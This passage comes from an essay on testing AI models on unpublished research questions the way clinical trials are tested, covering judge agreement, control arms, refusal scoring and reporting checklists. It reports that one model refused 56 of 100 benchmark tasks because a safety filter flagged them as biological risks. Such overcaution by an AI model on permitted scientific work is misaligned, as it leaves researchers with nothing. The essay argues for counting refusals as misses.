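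A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. If the judges had both chosen the true answer once, both rejected it 17 times and disagreed twice, they would have agreed on 90% of the outputs, but kappa would be only 0.44. Readers can therefore learn little from a 90% agreement rate unless they also know how often the judges gave each verdict.

In the stroke trials that Godolphin and colleagues reviewed, kappa between local doctors and committees was 0.83 on whether a death had a cardiovascular cause, but only 0.31 on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event. The second figure uses a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Judgements of research quality can be just as unreliable. Bao and colleagues found that independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the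 time, which is a kappa of 0.22 if chance agreement is 50%. Choosing among four written candidates should be easier than judging quality, but the organisers can check this by having the judges practise on old questions. If kappa in the practice round is below about 0.6, they should rewrite the rules before the trial starts.

High agreement does not show that the judges are right. Okabe and colleagues had ten experts compare the same 200 pairs of materials and checked their choices against a numerical score. If two experts each depart from the score on 20% of the material pairs, independently of each other, they should disagree with each other on 32%. In 44 of the 45 pairs of experts, the two experts disagreed less than this kind of calculation predicted, so the experts were departing from the score in the same direction. They may have done so because they shared a sound criterion, but judges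 in another field could agree because they share a mistake.

### Control arms

Beating chance shows that a system has some insight, but not that it is better than the alternatives. Three control arms would help show whether it is. Judges would assess the answers from every arm in the same way, without knowing their source.

An older model gets the same prompt and settings, which shows whether the new model has improved. Twenty questions can show this only if the difference is large. If the new model matches 12 answers and the old one matches 7, with 6 matched by both, they differ on 7 questions. The new model matches the answer on 6 of those. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that favourable to the new one about 6% of the time. On the 16 private tasks, Tu and colleagues detected no difference between any two of their 13 configurations.

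In the plain-search arm, someone who does not know the answer spends an hour with an ordinary search engine and writes down the explanation the literature best supports. If this person matches 10 of the 20 answers, most of what the AI needed was probably already published.

Human experts get the same packet as the AI and write an answer in the same format, so their results show how hard the questions are. *SciPredict* (2026) reports that models correctly predicted the results of experiments 14% to 26% of the time. That accuracy would look poor without the comparison to experts in the relevant fields, who were correct only about 20% of the time.

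With four answers to each of 20 questions and three judges, the trial needs 240 judgements. At 20 minutes each, that takes 80 hours, or 4 hours for each participating laboratory.

The organisers also need a rule for systems that refuse to answer. In the public part of their benchmark, Tu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused 56 of 100 tasks because a safety filter classed them as biological risks. It came second to last of the 13 configurations when refusals got the worst possible score, and first when refusals did not count. Clinical trials normally keep patients who stop treatment in the main analysis. An AI trial should likewise count refusals as misses in its main result, because a scientist who gets no answer has gained nothing. It should report the success rate on answered questions separately.

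### What does not carry over from medicine

AI companies replace their models within months and eventually withdraw the old ones, whereas a drug stays the same for decades. By the time a trial appears in a journal, its result may describe a model that nobody uses. To repeat the trial on the next model, the laboratories could prepare 40 questions, use 20 now and keep the rest sealed. The organisers should divide the questions at random so that the two sets are about equally difficult. The answers cannot stay sealed for long, though, because laboratories want to publish.

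Results from research questions are also harder to generalize than results from patients. Doctors can say which patients a trial represents, but nobody has a list of all research questions to sample from, so the result applies to questions like those the 20 laboratories happened to have. Success can also vary enormously between closely related questions, so a laboratory that tried only one might form a very good or very poor opinion of the AI. Tu and colleagues gave a perfect ranking a score of 1, with random rankings averaging 0. When agents ranked electrolytes by conductivity, every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95. When they ranked electrolytes from the same series by the range of voltages they can withstand, scores ran from −0.55 to 0.07.

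Running the same question many times does not solve this. If *n* outputs come in groups of *m* reruns and the results within a group have a correlation of *r*, they carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

independent outputs. Five questions with four runs each give 20 outputs, but if *r* is 0.8 they are worth only about 6. Twenty questions from one laboratory have a milder form of the same problem, because they often depend on the same background knowledge.

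Finally, scientists can recognise an idea and know who proposed it, whereas nobody can tell from a patient's test result who proposed the treatment. Decoys reduce this problem, since judges who have never heard the answer cannot recognise it among them. But a judge may already favour one of the four candidate explanations. The organisers can ask judges for their own best guess before showing them any outputs, then check whether they tend to vote for it.

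### Reporting guidelines

Medical journals ask researchers to follow checklists so that readers can see what they did. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items on AI to the standard checklist for randomised trials. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers early, small-scale studies of AI systems that help doctors make decisions, so it is closer to the way most scientists try out a chatbot. Several of their items apply to tests on research questions with little change:

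| Item | Guideline | What a scientist testing AI should report |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the system | Both | Exact model, date, reasoning setting, and whether web search was on |
| Selection of the input | Both | The full prompt and files, who wrote them, and what they left out |
| Human involvement in handling the input | CONSORT-AI | Every follow-up message and the expertise of whoever wrote it |
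| Analysis of errors | CONSORT-AI | All the wrong answers and how the researchers identified them |
| Access to the system | CONSORT-AI | Whether outsiders can run the same version |
| Changes during the study | DECIDE-AI | Any model update between the first question and the last |
| Users' training and learning curve | DECIDE-AI | Practice runs and earlier experience with the system |
| Agreement between users and the system | DECIDE-AI | How often the scientists rejected an output, and why |

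The items about patient eligibility and the system's place in medical care do not apply. Neither checklist covers decoys or who knew the answer, so a scientist would have to add both. Complete reporting lets readers see a test's weaknesses but does not fix them.

### A checklist for one afternoon

A scientist with a free afternoon and two willing colleagues can run a small version of this trial:

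- Choose a question that you have answered but not published, and that neither colleague knows the answer to. Write down the answer and three decoys, and email them to yourself before you open the chatbot.
- Have one colleague write the prompt from your description of the puzzle, and leave it as it is.
- Write down the model, its settings and the rule that only its first-ranked answer counts.
- Start a new conversation with the chatbot's memory switched off, in case you have discussed the finding with it before. Send the prompt once, with no follow-up questions, and save the output.
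- Send the same prompt to an older model.
- Remove the models' names, shuffle the two outputs, and ask both colleagues to match each one to the four candidates without consulting each other. Count a split vote as a miss.
- Publish the prompt, outputs, candidates and votes whatever the result, and state that a guess had one chance in four.

Twenty scientists could approximate the full trial if they agreed on these rules, registered their questions before running them, and pooled the results of an afternoon's work each.
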